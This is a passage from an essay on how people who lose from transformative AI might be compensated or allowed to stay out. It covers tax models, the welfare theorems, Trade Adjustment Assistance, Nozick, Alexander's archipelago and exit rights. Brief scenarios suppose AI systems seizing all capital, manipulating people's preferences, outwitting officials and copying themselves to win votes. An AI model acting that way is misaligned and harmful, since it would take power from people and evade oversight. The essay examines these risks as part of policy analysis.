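The translator and the engineer's combined income always rises, so some tax rate always leaves both at least as well off as before. The lowest such rate goes up and then comes down, because the translator can't lose more than her whole income while the engineer's keeps growing. A government that promised only to prevent losses could therefore cut the rate later in the transition, but sharing the gains equally would require the rate to keep rising.

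Compensation is hardest to afford at the beginning. When AI has doubled productivity, the engineer has gained about $21,000 and the translator has lost about $15,000, so compensating her fully would take 70% of his gain. When productivity has risen a hundredfold, it would take 10%. But by then, on the Uehiro essay's argument about timing, workers may have lost much of their power to demand compensation.

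If a single company controls AI, it charges more and sells less than competing companies would, so translators' wages fall less, engineers' wages rise less, and the economy produces less. Jackson and Kanik find that a tax on the company's profits would at first raise too little to compensate the translators, because the company starts with a small margin on small sales, while competition from AI lowers every translator's wage at once. With the assumptions behind the table, profits don't cover the translators' losses until AI is about 5.9 times as productive as at the start, and until then the government would have to tax engineers too. A cap on the price of AI would leave engineers better off even after tax, because the economy would produce more.

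Retraining would not narrow the wage gap in this model, because the ratio between the two wages depends on how productive AI is and not on how many people do each job. A translator who became an engineer would earn an engineer's wage, but the remaining translators would be as far behind engineers as before.

Jackson and Kanik leave out the cost of retraining and assume that taxes never discourage work. Real taxes would discourage some work, which would reduce the gains. The smallest tax restores only the income the translator had before AI improved, so she would probably need a larger payment to be as well off as she would be in a future without transformative AI.

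### Where the money would come from if wages disappeared

A tax on engineers can't pay for compensation if AI also does their work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers who would receive the economy's income in five scenarios.

| Scenario | Who receives the income in the long run | What redistribution can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Workers and owners of machines | Inequality rises and then falls back, so ordinary policies help |
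| AI does some essential tasks alone | Workers and owners of machines, after a longer period of high income from AI | Much the same, but the disruption may last longer |
| AI does every essential task | Almost entirely owners of machines, such as computers and robots | Only policies that share or tax this capital have a lasting effect |
| AI systems run their own economy beside the human one | Increasingly the AI systems | People can share only the human part, a shrinking fraction of the whole |
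| AI systems take all the capital | Whoever the AI systems choose | Nothing |

When AI does every essential task, owners of AI software don't keep the gains for long. Software can spread to every available machine, so the machines are the scarce resource. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect a "token tax" on the use of AI models to reduce inequality at first and then lose its effect. Taxes on land and energy are harder to evade, since nobody can move land abroad, but natural resources currently earn less than 5% of all income.

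Without redistribution, the new income would go to people who already own capital, and ownership is much more concentrated than earnings. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues cite estimates of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for ownership of shares in public companies.

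They favour either taxing capital to pay for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, or giving everyone a share of the capital itself, known as universal basic capital. A cash payment must rise with income from capital, or growth will soon make it trivial. Shares rise in value automatically, but people must not be able to sell them, or ownership could become concentrated again.

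*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders such proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do people's jobs.) Relying on rich people's philanthropy gives citizens none. A basic income gives them a little, because they can vote for the government that taxes the owners. With a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns shares and pays out the dividends, which it keeps receiving if a company moves abroad. Basic capital makes citizens shareholders directly. In an extreme version, each person would also have a switch that could shut down some of the machines, much as workers can now go on strike.

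The case for more control is that owners and governments may stop paying people whose work they no longer need, a risk discussed under premise 5. Trammell and Ho point out that developed countries already support many people whose work earns little, especially the elderly. They also ask why governments shouldn't hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. One answer is that many people would save too little. Another is that widely spread ownership protects everyone from domination by a few owners, so individuals would buy fewer shares than is good for society.

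All these schemes pay people whether or not they have lost anything. If the economy grew a thousandfold, this would hardly matter for financial losses, because 1% of the economy, shared equally among everyone alive, would give each person ten times today's average income. With much smaller growth, an equal payment could be generous for most people and still leave a well-paid translator poorer.

### What the welfare theorems promise

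Two results called the welfare theorems are why economists often think a market economy could compensate losers without giving up efficiency. According to the First Welfare Theorem, a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome if there is a market for everything people care about, nobody can influence prices, and everyone would always like a little more of something. Suppose some other arrangement would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana's share must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already, and everyone else's must cost at least as much as what they have now. In total, the arrangement would cost more than anything the economy can produce at those prices, so it isn't possible.

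The theorem does not ensure that the translator does well, because an outcome in which she earns $5,000 and the engineer earns $500,000 can be efficient. The hope of compensation rests on the Second Welfare Theorem, according to which a society can reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing what people own and then leaving the market alone. This second theorem needs further assumptions, including that production has no large economies of scale. AI fits that assumption badly because a frontier model costs a great deal to train and very little to copy, which is why Growiec and colleagues expect natural monopolies.

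Markets can also waste some of the gains before anyone shares them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models competing firms that each automate more than they would if they decided together, because part of the cost falls on others. Workers and owners both end up worse off than under the joint decision, and no transfer between them can make the result efficient. But this loss is measured against the best level of automation, so both groups might still be better off than they would be without AI.

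*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) examines what happens to the First Welfare Theorem when AI systems make choices for people. Suppose a woman's AI shopping agent has learned her tastes imperfectly. It may buy things she wouldn't have chosen, so market clearing no longer shows that she got the best she could afford. Perrier proves that a limit on the agent's errors also limits her loss. If the agent values every option she can afford within $50 of her own valuation, its choice is worth at most $100 less to her than the best one.

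A company might also use AI to change what its customers want, or AI might produce certificates so convincing that genuine and fraudulent goods sell at the same price. Economists know all these problems in other forms, and taxes, liability rules or audits could in principle correct them. Perrier claims that AI could make them much more common. When they occur, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome, though the outcome might still be efficient.

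Compensation faces greater difficulties. A second paper, *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026), lists seven conditions that must hold for the standard proof of the Second Welfare Theorem to show that prices, payments and legal rights will produce the intended outcome. One is that nobody manipulates people's preferences between when they are paid and when they spend the money. Suppose the government pays the translator enough to keep the life she had, and an AI company then persuades her to want a much more expensive one. Her payment and the prices have not changed, but the payment no longer buys the life she wants. A company that had to compensate her itself could instead persuade her to mind her loss less.

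Another condition is a settled rule about whose welfare counts. If AI systems count and one of them makes a million copies of itself after the government has set the payments, the plan no longer matches the population. Officials must also be able to check that people received what the plan intended, which is difficult if AI systems can outwit those officials. Perrier leaves open whether another method could succeed where the standard proof fails.

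### Losses that governments can't see or money can't replace

The Second Welfare Theorem also assumes that the government knows whom to pay and how much. Suppose AI costs one worker $10,000 a year and another $40,000, while the winners gain $60,000. This is a potential Pareto improvement, but if the government can't tell the two workers apart, each has a reason to claim the larger loss. Paying both $40,000 would cost $80,000, which is more than the winners gained. Paying both $25,000 would cost $50,000 but leave one of them $15,000 short. A change can therefore pass the Kaldor–Hicks test even when the government has no feasible way to compensate everyone fully.

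Pay records help, but they show only what someone used to earn, not what she would have earned without AI or how much she valued the work apart from the money.

Some people might not accept any sum for losing their work, sense of purpose or community. Perrier calls a right non-fungible if no amount of goods could make up for changing it, and proves that prices and payments alone can't bring about an outcome that depends on such a right. The law has to protect the right directly. Perrier is writing about rights to make one's own decisions, but someone might feel the same way about a job. It is hard to know how many people would refuse any sum and how many would accept a large enough one.

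Whether the gains could compensate every loser depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. On Drexler's logarithmic measure, every doubling of income is worth the same, so a thousandfold increase is worth about ten doublings, enough to outweigh a very large loss of another kind. But if each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, unlimited wealth is worth only twice as much as the first doubling. No payment could then compensate someone for a loss of purpose that hurts three times as much as the first doubling helps. If extra money loses its value quickly, people are less inclined to fight over shares, but money is also less able to make up for their other losses.

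Money can buy substitutes for some of these things. Trammell and Ho mention that people could spend a basic income on a family farm, which would give them work of a kind. A workplace or a town is harder to buy back because it depends on what other people do. Lost status is a separate problem, since restoring one person's status may lower someone else's.

Many losers will also live in countries that have no claim on the gains. If an American company's AI replaces call-centre workers in the Philippines, the profits arise mainly in the United States, and American voters may see no reason to send them abroad. Growiec and colleagues note that it makes no difference to people in the importing country whether the income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. If only one country taxes capital, the capital may move elsewhere, so they think basic income and basic capital would work better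 with international coordination. One proposal they describe would base companies' contributions on their sales in each country, which would give them less reason to move abroad. But a poor country where AI companies sell little would still collect little, even if AI had destroyed its export industries.

### What happened after China's exports grew

American trade with China shows how compensation can fail even when a country has a programme for it. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that Chinese competition eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the decline in those years. These jobs were a small part of the American labour market, but the losses were concentrated in places that made goods such as furniture, textiles and home electronics.

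Economists expected the affected workers to move away or change industries, but few did. By 2013, growth in other jobs had made up for the number lost in manufacturing, but the new jobs mostly paid less and went to other people, including immigrants and young adults who had been children when the competition began. Most of the original factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired. In 2019 their earnings were still lower than those of similar workers in less exposed places, although workers who had started in the top third of earners had largely caught up. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that income per person in the more exposed places was also still depressed in 2019. Even a full local recovery would not by itself meet the Pareto test, because new jobs for other people do not offset the original workers' losses.

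*Learning the right lessons from the China shock*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally supports free markets, draws a different lesson. It cites Feenstra, Ma and Xu, who found that exports created 379,000 more jobs between 1991 and 2011 than Chinese imports destroyed. It also argues that the case for trade rests on consumption, not jobs. Even if both points are right, trade with China resembles change B, which passes the strict test only if the winners compensate the losers.

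The United States set up a programme to make such payments, Trade Adjustment Assistance, in 1962. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) traces the idea back to Kaldor's 1939 argument about compensation. Workers could receive up to 75% of their old wage for a year, including unemployment insurance, if they could show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. In the first six years, workers and firms filed 26 applications and officials approved none. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and by 1981 the programme had covered 1.3 million workers. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years, under the Reagan administration.

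The programme, which lapsed in 2022, covered about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. The higher estimate of job losses to Chinese competition is 2 million over seven years, or about 285,000 a year. So even if every worker in the programme had lost their job to that competition, the programme would have missed more than half of the losers.

People who did get help may have gained a lot. An evaluation published in 2012 estimated that the programme had a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant, but it followed workers for only four years, during a deep recession. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose cases happened to go to lenient officials with those who got strict ones. Workers gave up about $10,000 in income while they retrained under the programme, but retraining raised their earnings by about $50,000 over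 ten years. In another study, Hyman and two colleagues found that wage insurance, which covers part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one, raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and paid for itself. Hyman's method is more convincing than the 2012 evaluation's because it avoids comparing people who sought help with people who didn't. But both of his studies measure gains relative to workers who didn't receive help, so they can't show that anyone was as well off as before losing the job.

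Proving the cause of a job loss would be harder with AI than with imports, because AI could affect almost every occupation at once. Leibenluft therefore suggests making most aid available to all displaced workers, whatever the cause, and adding targeted support for unusual harms. A translator would then not have to prove that she lost her job to AI, but the aid would still miss people who never got the job. Autor and colleagues attribute 56% of the long-term fall in manufacturing employment in places exposed to import competition to young people who did not enter the industry. Those young people had no layoff to report, and some probably earned less for the rest of their lives.

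## Proposals for letting people join or stay out

The argument depends less on payments if premise 3 is true and anyone who declines transformative AI can keep a life at least as good as before. Most proposals for making this possible resemble an idea that Nozick published in 1974.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick looks for the best possible world, but the best world for him won't be the best for you. So he imagines that you can create any world you like, including its inhabitants, just by thinking of it. The inhabitants can stay in your world or create their own and move there, and people can leave those worlds in the same way. Nozick calls a world an "association" if everyone in it may leave for any other such world they can imagine, and an "east-berlin" if some of them may not.

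An association is stable if no member can imagine another that they would rather join and that they believe would last. You couldn't be a monarch who exploited everyone else, because your subjects would all leave for an otherwise identical association without you. More generally, no smaller group within a stable association could make all its members better off by leaving together.

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla can produce 90 together, any two can produce 50, and nobody can produce anything alone. If Ana takes 50 and the others get 20 each, Ben and Carla will leave, since they can have 25 each without her. The most she can take if they are to stay is 40, which is what her membership adds. An equal split of 30 each is stable, because no pair can do better on its own.

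Nozick goes further and argues that associations would compete for members until everyone received the full value of what they add. That can't happen in this example, since 40 each would come to 120, and he admits that his argument is intuitive and overly simple. The upper limit on what members receive still matters for AI, because an association won't admit someone who would leave its members worse off unless they are generous, and a person whose work AI can do may have little to offer. But Nozick points out that people can benefit greatly from living among others while taking almost nothing from them, so some communities might welcome people just for their company.

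Nozick also forbids you to design people in a way that you know will make them prefer your world, for instance by giving them a history of conditioning. Otherwise you could imagine people who want nothing more than to be your slaves, and they would never leave. Nobody in 1974 could have conditioned a whole population in this way, but a government with very persuasive AI might come closer. Its community could then be stable only because the government had shaped what people wanted.

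Nozick doubts that any one community could suit everyone. He lists about forty people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses, and asks whether the best society for all of them would be rural or urban, luxurious or austere, religious or not. He concludes that utopia is a framework in which people can found many kinds of community, join any that will admit them, and leave when they wish. He equates this framework with a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud.

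He also describes four ways in which the real world differs from the model. We can't create the people we would like to live with, so a community may attract too few members to survive. Communities affect one another and need some way to settle disputes. Learning about other communities and moving to them takes time and money. And some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick still thinks more people could come close to the life they want with many communities than with one. This claim is weaker than premise 3, which covers everyone who declines.

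Because of these differences, staying somewhere doesn't show that people like it. A man may remain in a village because he can't afford to move, or because his neighbours would punish him for trying. Bader concludes in *The framework for utopia* that stability is a sign of utopia only when nobody is coerced and moving costs nothing. So if few people left a community of stayers after AI arrived, that would be poor evidence that its members were no worse off.

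Nozick distinguishes people who are content to live by their own ideals from missionaries, who want to persuade others, and imperialists, who are willing to force them. Under his framework, imperialists may found a community and run it as they like, but they may not impose their ideals on anyone else, so their preferences about how others live can go unsatisfied. Bader also points out that the framework could in principle satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community at once. Preferences about other people's communities, or about the framework itself, often conflict, so the framework can leave nobody worse off only if premise 4 is true and such preferences don't count.

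### Archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander developed a similar idea in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), starting from a problem with the liberal rule that people may do anything that doesn't harm others. A cigarette billboard doesn't injure anyone directly, but it leads more people to smoke. Colleagues' open boxes of doughnuts made it much harder for Alexander to stick to a diet. If the law ignores such indirect harms, people can't have the kind of community they want, but if it forbids them all, every group will try to ban whatever it thinks corrupts society.

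Alexander's solution is to let people with similar ideals live together. He imagines a wizard who discovers an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Each colony has a charter and can be anything from a direct democracy to an absolute monarchy. A central government called UniGov forbids war between colonies and enforces the ban with an army to which they all contribute. It also stops them from harming one another in other ways, such as by emitting carbon. Each colony decides how much outside media to let in, so nobody may bring televisions to people who have chosen to live without them.

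UniGov's most important job is to protect children, who didn't choose their colony. Alexander gives the example of a girl in a conservative Christian colony who grows up to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can get a free ticket to another colony at the nearest UniGov embassy, and UniGov will punish anyone who tries to stop her or threatens her family. But a younger child might not know that she can leave, or might feel that leaving would betray her parents. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on how people raise children, and sends a teacher to every colony to tell children about the others. The teacher also tells them that the capital admits anyone and that UniGov offers a ship to people who want to found a new colony.

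Free exit creates a problem for colonies that tax people heavily to pay for good schools. Parents could move in while their children are young and leave once the children have grown up. Alexander suggests that UniGov could make those who leave pay higher taxes in their new homes. UniGov might keep the money rather than give it to the old colony, so that the girl who left the Christian colony wouldn't have to support the people who oppressed her.

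Two of UniGov's rules are in tension, because a colony may keep out all foreign films and books but must admit the teacher. If the same rules applied to AI, a community of stayers would have to let someone tell its children about the longer lives and new abilities available elsewhere. Some parents would think this had already ruined the life they were promised. Alexander sides with the children, and he is right to do so if premise 3 is about people rather than cultures.

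The archipelago is also empty when the colonists arrive, so the first generation chooses both its rules and its neighbours. AI would arrive in towns where people who want it already live beside people who don't.

### Dividing the world by technology

One way to apply the idea to AI is to give different places different levels of technology. This already happens to some extent. The Amish decide as communities which machines to accept, and India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants reject contact. After AI, some regions could keep roughly today's technology while others allowed brain implants or far more radical changes. Superintelligent systems could be barred from governing regions that had not accepted them. AI systems and uploaded minds, which don't need air or food, might mostly live in space.

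Stayers would be protected from the new technology within their region. Some governments reserve fishing rights for indigenous peoples and keep more efficient boats out of the same waters. Similarly, a region could keep its translators in work by forbidding AI translation, at least for customers who live there.

Moving to a region with more technology would probably be easier than moving back, so someone who joins as an experiment may be making a permanent choice. A woman of 70 who had lived without AI could leave for a place that offered treatments for ageing. If she later regretted it, she would still remember what she had seen, and her old neighbours might not want her back, particularly if an implant had made her far more capable than they were.

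It is also unclear how the regions would form. The first person to get an implant can't move to a city for people with implants, because none exists yet. Either existing cities accept the early adopters, so the stayers there have neighbours with implants, or the early adopters have to wait to get implants until enough others want to move with them.

A different approach is to give each person a right to an ordinary life in their own body, on Earth and in physical reality. This would forbid killing someone and running a simulation of them instead, even if the simulation had a better life. People would have this right wherever they lived, so they wouldn't need to belong to a community of people who had chosen to stay out.

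North Sentinel Island shows that such a right cannot give its people both an informed choice and a life undisturbed by the information. If the right belongs to each islander, each should be able to choose, so a mother there should know that outsiders have medicines that could save her child. But telling her would end the way of life the right was meant to protect. If the right belongs to the islanders as a group, outsiders can leave them alone, but someone who would have chosen to leave never learns that she could.

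### Earth for some values and distant galaxies for others

The online essay *Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing space and time between two kinds of values. Mundane values are about ordinary things such as family, parties and the admiration of friends, and even a whole galaxy of resources would hardly satisfy them better than Earth does. Exotic values, such as maximising total well-being, can always be satisfied further with more resources, and it matters little for them where or when the good things happen. So mundane values could get Earth and the near future, and exotic values could get distant galaxies and the far future.

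In the essay's small model of the bargain, one side values the nearby resources at 100 points and the distant ones at 1, and the other side does the reverse. If they split both kinds equally, each gets 50.5 points. If each takes the kind it prefers, each gets 100 of a possible 101 points.

The essay imagines layers around Earth that become steadily stranger. Level 0 is our world without horrors such as extreme poverty and factory farming. People live for centuries at level 2, have partly mechanical bodies at level 5, and live in simulations at level 6. The minds at level 7 are no longer human. Level 9 consists of matter arranged to satisfy our values in some ideal form, and may contain no conscious beings.

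The author thinks this outcome is desirable but unlikely. It depends on four premises. The table lists the author's probability for each premise and one way the premise could fail.

| Premise | Probability | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care most about them | 75% | Humanity dies out before dividing anything |
| Both kinds of values have similar influence when the division happens | 50% | One side, or an AI with alien goals, has most of the power |
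| They still want different resources | 45% | People seeking status start competing for galaxies |
| The division lasts | 30% | Later generations or AI systems break the agreement |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. The author calls this a naive calculation and would readily change the numbers. The chance that all the premises are true is higher if what makes one true also tends to make the others true. The 5% also leaves out other arrangements that might protect stayers, so their overall chance of being all right could be higher.

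The essay describes a bargain between values, and most people hold both kinds. The author, for example, wants to have parties at the weekend and also to maximise total well-being. An agreement could therefore satisfy both kinds of values almost completely and still be bad for some individuals. If a mine owner and a poet both have mundane values, giving Earth to those values doesn't settle what happens to the valley where they both live.

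The proposal also calls for firewalls that stop information from the outer levels from reaching the inner ones, for several reasons. People who want an ordinary life don't want it to feel like science fiction, they might find it hard to care about ordinary things if they knew what was happening elsewhere, and powerful beings in distant galaxies might otherwise influence them. But the firewalls would keep people in lives that are, by most measures of welfare, worse than those in the outer levels. To make up for this, people from levels 0 to 6 would move to a higher level when they died, if they would endorse the move on reflection. Those who believe that death should be final would die without being moved.

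This treats stayers very differently from Alexander's archipelago, where a teacher makes sure that every child knows about the alternatives. Nobody behind a firewall knows about them, so we can't tell from people's staying whether they prefer to. When they die, someone else has to predict what they would have wanted, and a mistake in either direction would be very serious.

One reader asked whether people who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth. The author replied that this was plausible, unless people with mundane values didn't mind immortal neighbours. A woman who hoped to spend 300 years in her home town might then have to choose between living that long and staying there. She would be no worse off than without AI, so she would have no complaint under premise 3, but she would lose something valuable because of what her neighbours prefer. The author also suggests that everyone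 could stay on Earth while copies of them lived in space, which would help her only if she thought of a copy as herself.

Other conflicts are about the same piece of land. The author concedes that some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were demolished to make room for it. Another reader pointed out that one person may see wild nature as a place of terrible suffering, while another would find a world managed by AI unbearable. The author answered that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care more about the universe as a whole, and that exceptions seem rare. Even if they are rare, a single person left worse off would be enough to fail the strict Pareto test.

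### Adapting the institutions we have

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib doubt that we need a new scheme for dividing humanity. They argue that markets and democratic governments are the best way to manage even a future with transformative AI and settlements across space. They point out that Marx correctly saw that early industry pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, but failed to foresee how liberal societies would respond. They imagine many inhabited planets that trade with one another, some of them fairly isolated and self-governing. The planets would belong to nested federations, with larger federations imposing fewer rules.

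The vote would then be the main protection for people who lose from AI. If AI replaced most workers, most voters would want redistribution, and leaders would have to provide it to stay in office. Goldstein and Salib recognise that giving AI systems votes could undermine this protection, because anyone with enough computing power could produce millions of loyal voters. They suggest that a constitution could limit AI systems' share of the vote or how fast the systems multiply. They also suggest that systems which only carry out a person's wishes should have no vote.

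This is a better answer for people who lose income than for people who want their town to stay as it is. Displaced workers might be a majority, but those who want no change could easily be a minority, which can be outvoted unless the constitution protects it. Economic growth would also change the town without anyone voting for it.

Goldstein and Salib criticise two proposals that would put off decisions about the long-term future. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes viatopia, a society that is on track for a nearly ideal future but has not decided what that future is. Such a society might be rich, peaceful and at little risk of catastrophe, and would keep many options open. One version of viatopia is the long reflection, which MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed earlier. This would be a period of safety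 in which people work out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies.

MacAskill argues for viatopia on the grounds that the obvious alternatives are worse. Past utopias mostly look terrible to later generations, and ours probably would too. Dealing with the most urgent problems one at a time is more modest, but AI may bring many enormous problems at once. That approach also doesn't help us decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but can still see that a good education would help.

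In a footnote, MacAskill defines viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib object that aiming for this threshold could justify a coup. Suppose a coup by a small group with good values had a 20% chance of reaching a society worth 50% of the best outcome, while democracy was certain to reach one worth 45%. The coup would have an expected value of only 10%, but it would offer the only chance of a viatopia. The objection works only against someone who wants to maximise the chance of crossing the threshold, which MacAskill's definition doesn't require. He also allows for the view that a future that began with a dictator seizing power could never count as nearly ideal.

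Goldstein and Salib's objection to the long reflection is harder to answer. Even ordinary growth would transform the world during a 200-year reflection, unless the reflection held growth back. MacAskill's essay partly avoids the problem by noting that AI could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly, so the reflection might not take long. But Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if the AI reached conclusions most people rejected. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, and persuasion alone might not make much difference. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds that making the world safe enough for a long reflection would probably require large, irreversible decisions about AI and global government, which are among the decisions the reflection was supposed to consider.

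A long reflection would also give stayers much of what they want by making joiners wait. If it held back ordinary growth too, it would satisfy premise 3 but leave joiners worse off than in a future without transformative AI. A viatopia need not leave them worse off. MacAskill suggests that Nozick's framework and Alexander's archipelago could be kinds of viatopia, and Goldstein and Salib accept that their liberalism might be one.

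The table compares the arrangements that would let some people join while others stay out.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | What separates people | What stayers receive | Whether people can switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | Each person, if a community will admit them | Membership of different communities | A community of their own, if enough people want it | Yes |
| Archipelago | The founders of each colony, then each member | Islands and limits on outside media | Control over most outside influences | Yes, with a free ticket and sometimes a tax |
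| Regions with different technology | Each region | Location and local bans | Protection from AI within the region | Easily towards more technology, perhaps not back |
| A right to an ordinary life | Each person | Nothing except the right | A normal life on Earth | Yes, if they know about the alternatives |
| Stratified utopia | Whoever divides up space | Distance and firewalls | Earth and the near future | At death, if they would endorse it |
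| Long-term liberalism | Voters and consumers | The borders of self-governing communities | Votes, property and a share of taxes | Depends on local laws |

### Three rules and one household

"Voluntary" may refer to any of three rules for these arrangements. Under individual opt-in, nothing changes for a person who hasn't agreed to it. Under community opt-in, a town or country decides for everyone who lives there. Under an opt-out default, everyone joins except those who refuse.

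These rules would affect everyone in a household like Maya's. Maya wants nothing to do with AI, but her husband Daniel wants to join. Her father Luis, who is 74, never answers official letters, and her daughter Elsa is eight.

| | Individual opt-in | Town votes to stay out | Town votes to join | Opt-out default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Stays out | Stays out | Joins or moves away | Stays out, after refusing |
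| Daniel | Joins | Stays out or moves away | Joins | Joins |
| Luis | Stays out | Stays out | Joins | Joins |
| Elsa | Joins only if the rule lets Daniel decide alone | Stays out | Joins | Stays out only if the rule lets Maya decide alone |

Luis does nothing in every column, so the rule determines what happens to him. Elsa's future depends on what the law does when her parents disagree. She stays out if both parents must agree to her joining, and she joins if both must agree to refuse. Alexander's teacher would help Elsa choose for herself later, provided nobody had already made an irreversible choice for her.

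Only individual opt-in guarantees that Maya's way of life won't change without her consent. If the town votes to join, she can keep that way of life only by moving, and she may lose her house, friends and job. Nozick and Alexander both insist on a right to leave because it makes community opt-in much less harsh, but people who lose the vote can still end up worse off than before.

Even individual opt-in can't guarantee that a household stays together. If joining means taking a new medicine, Daniel can take it and still live with Maya. If it means living in a region that Maya won't enter, one of them has to give way or they have to separate. If they separate, Maya loses her husband, even though she keeps every part of her old life that was hers alone. Keeping joiners and stayers in separate places therefore protects communities partly by dividing families like theirs.

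The opt-out default looks like the worst of the three rules for stayers, but there is a serious argument for it. If the new medicine would give Luis another 30 healthy years, a rule that treats his silence as refusal could deprive him of most of his remaining life. His silence is weak evidence of either consent or refusal, so it matters more how easily he could reverse the change. He can stop taking a daily pill as soon as he objects, but if the default is to upload his mind and destroy his body, he may not learn that he could have refused until it is too late.

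## What makes a right to leave usable

Nearly every arrangement that would let some people join and others stay out relies on a right to leave. Defenders of this right expect that people who dislike their community will go somewhere better, and that communities will treat people well to keep them. The economist Albert Hirschman examined whether the threat of departure improves organisations in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and found that departures can also make a failing organisation worse.

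### Leaving and complaining

People let down by an organisation can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or stay and try to change it, which he calls voice. When customers leave, a firm loses money, so its managers have a reason to find out what went wrong. Voice takes more effort, but managers learn from it what the problem is. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is an attachment that makes people stay and complain when leaving would be easier. Managers take complaints more seriously from people who could credibly leave, so exit and voice can support each other.

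Exit and voice can also work against each other. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts how Hirschman tried to explain why Nigeria's railways performed so poorly when they had to compete with trucks. The businesses that shipped cargo had the most reason to complain, but they quickly switched to trucks. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so the managers didn't much mind losing the revenue, and the customers who would have complained were gone. Hirschman thought an American public school might suffer in the same way when the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools.

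A village of stayers could have this problem too. Suppose 55 of its 100 adults want the clinic to use AI for diagnosis, enough to win a vote. If the 20 who want it most leave for a place with far more AI, only 35 of the remaining 80 are in favour, and the clinic stays as it is. The right to leave has helped the 20 but left the other 35 without a majority.

Threatening to leave puts no pressure on a community that is glad to see people go. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, describes the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Some left by choice, but the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, sent others away because polygamy required fewer young men than young women. Many people could similarly have little leverage in a community where machines do most of the work, since it would lose little if they left.

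Hirschman returned to the subject after the fall of the Berlin Wall. For decades, East Germany had lost potential opposition leaders to the West, but in 1989 the sight of thousands leaving through Hungary helped prompt those who remained to protest. So departures can weaken protest, but they can also encourage it by showing those who stay how many others are unhappy.

### Choosing among towns

The economist Charles Tiebout made the best-known argument that free movement can give people the government they want. Governments struggle to learn how much people value services such as parks and police, because anyone who expects to pay according to their answer has a reason to understate how much they value them. In "A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures" (1956), Tiebout pointed out that people reveal what they want by where they live. If one town offers excellent schools for $6,000 a year in taxes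 and another offers basic schools for $2,000, a family's choice of town shows which it prefers at those prices. With enough towns, everyone could get roughly the services they are willing to pay for.

Tiebout knew this was an extreme case and listed seven assumptions behind it. The table covers whether each would hold between communities with and without advanced AI.

| Tiebout's assumption | With and without advanced AI |
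|---|---|
| People can move freely to the town that suits them best | Fails if joining changes people permanently |
| They know what every town offers | Fails if communities filter information, or if nobody can imagine an enhanced life beforehand |
| There are many towns to choose from | Doubtful for stayers, who may be too few to fill many towns |
| People live on dividends, so jobs don't tie them to a place | More realistic than today, if everyone owns a share of the capital |
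| One town's services neither help nor harm another town | Fails for dangerous AI systems and engineered diseases |
| Each town has an ideal size, at which services cost least per person | Plausible for stayers, unclear where AI systems can copy themselves |
| Towns below that size seek newcomers, and larger ones don't | Fails if a town with AI has no use for more people |

The assumption about dividends was very unrealistic in 1956, and it is the only one that AI might make more accurate. Free movement matters most for premise 3. In Tiebout's model, a family that chooses badly can move again the next year, so one mistake does little harm. If a move is permanent, people have to choose well the first time, with less information than Tiebout assumed they had.

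### Whether permission to leave is enough

The political philosopher Chandran Kukathas thinks a community is legitimate if its members are free to leave, however illiberal its rules are. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton 2021) explains the title of Kukathas's book *The Liberal Archipelago*: a liberal society is like a sea in which people move between islands, and the islands need not be liberal. Most liberals agree that freedom to leave is necessary, but Norton notes that Kukathas is unusual in also thinking it sufficient.

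Kukathas argues that nobody has the authority to force another person to belong to a group, so anyone may leave. He calls this the individual's only fundamental right. He thinks outsiders may not reform the group, because many people don't share the liberal ideal of a life that each person has chosen after reflection. Under his view, the enforcing authority doesn't have to judge whether a monastery or an Amish farm is a good place to live, which is an advantage when its judgement would bind everyone on Earth.

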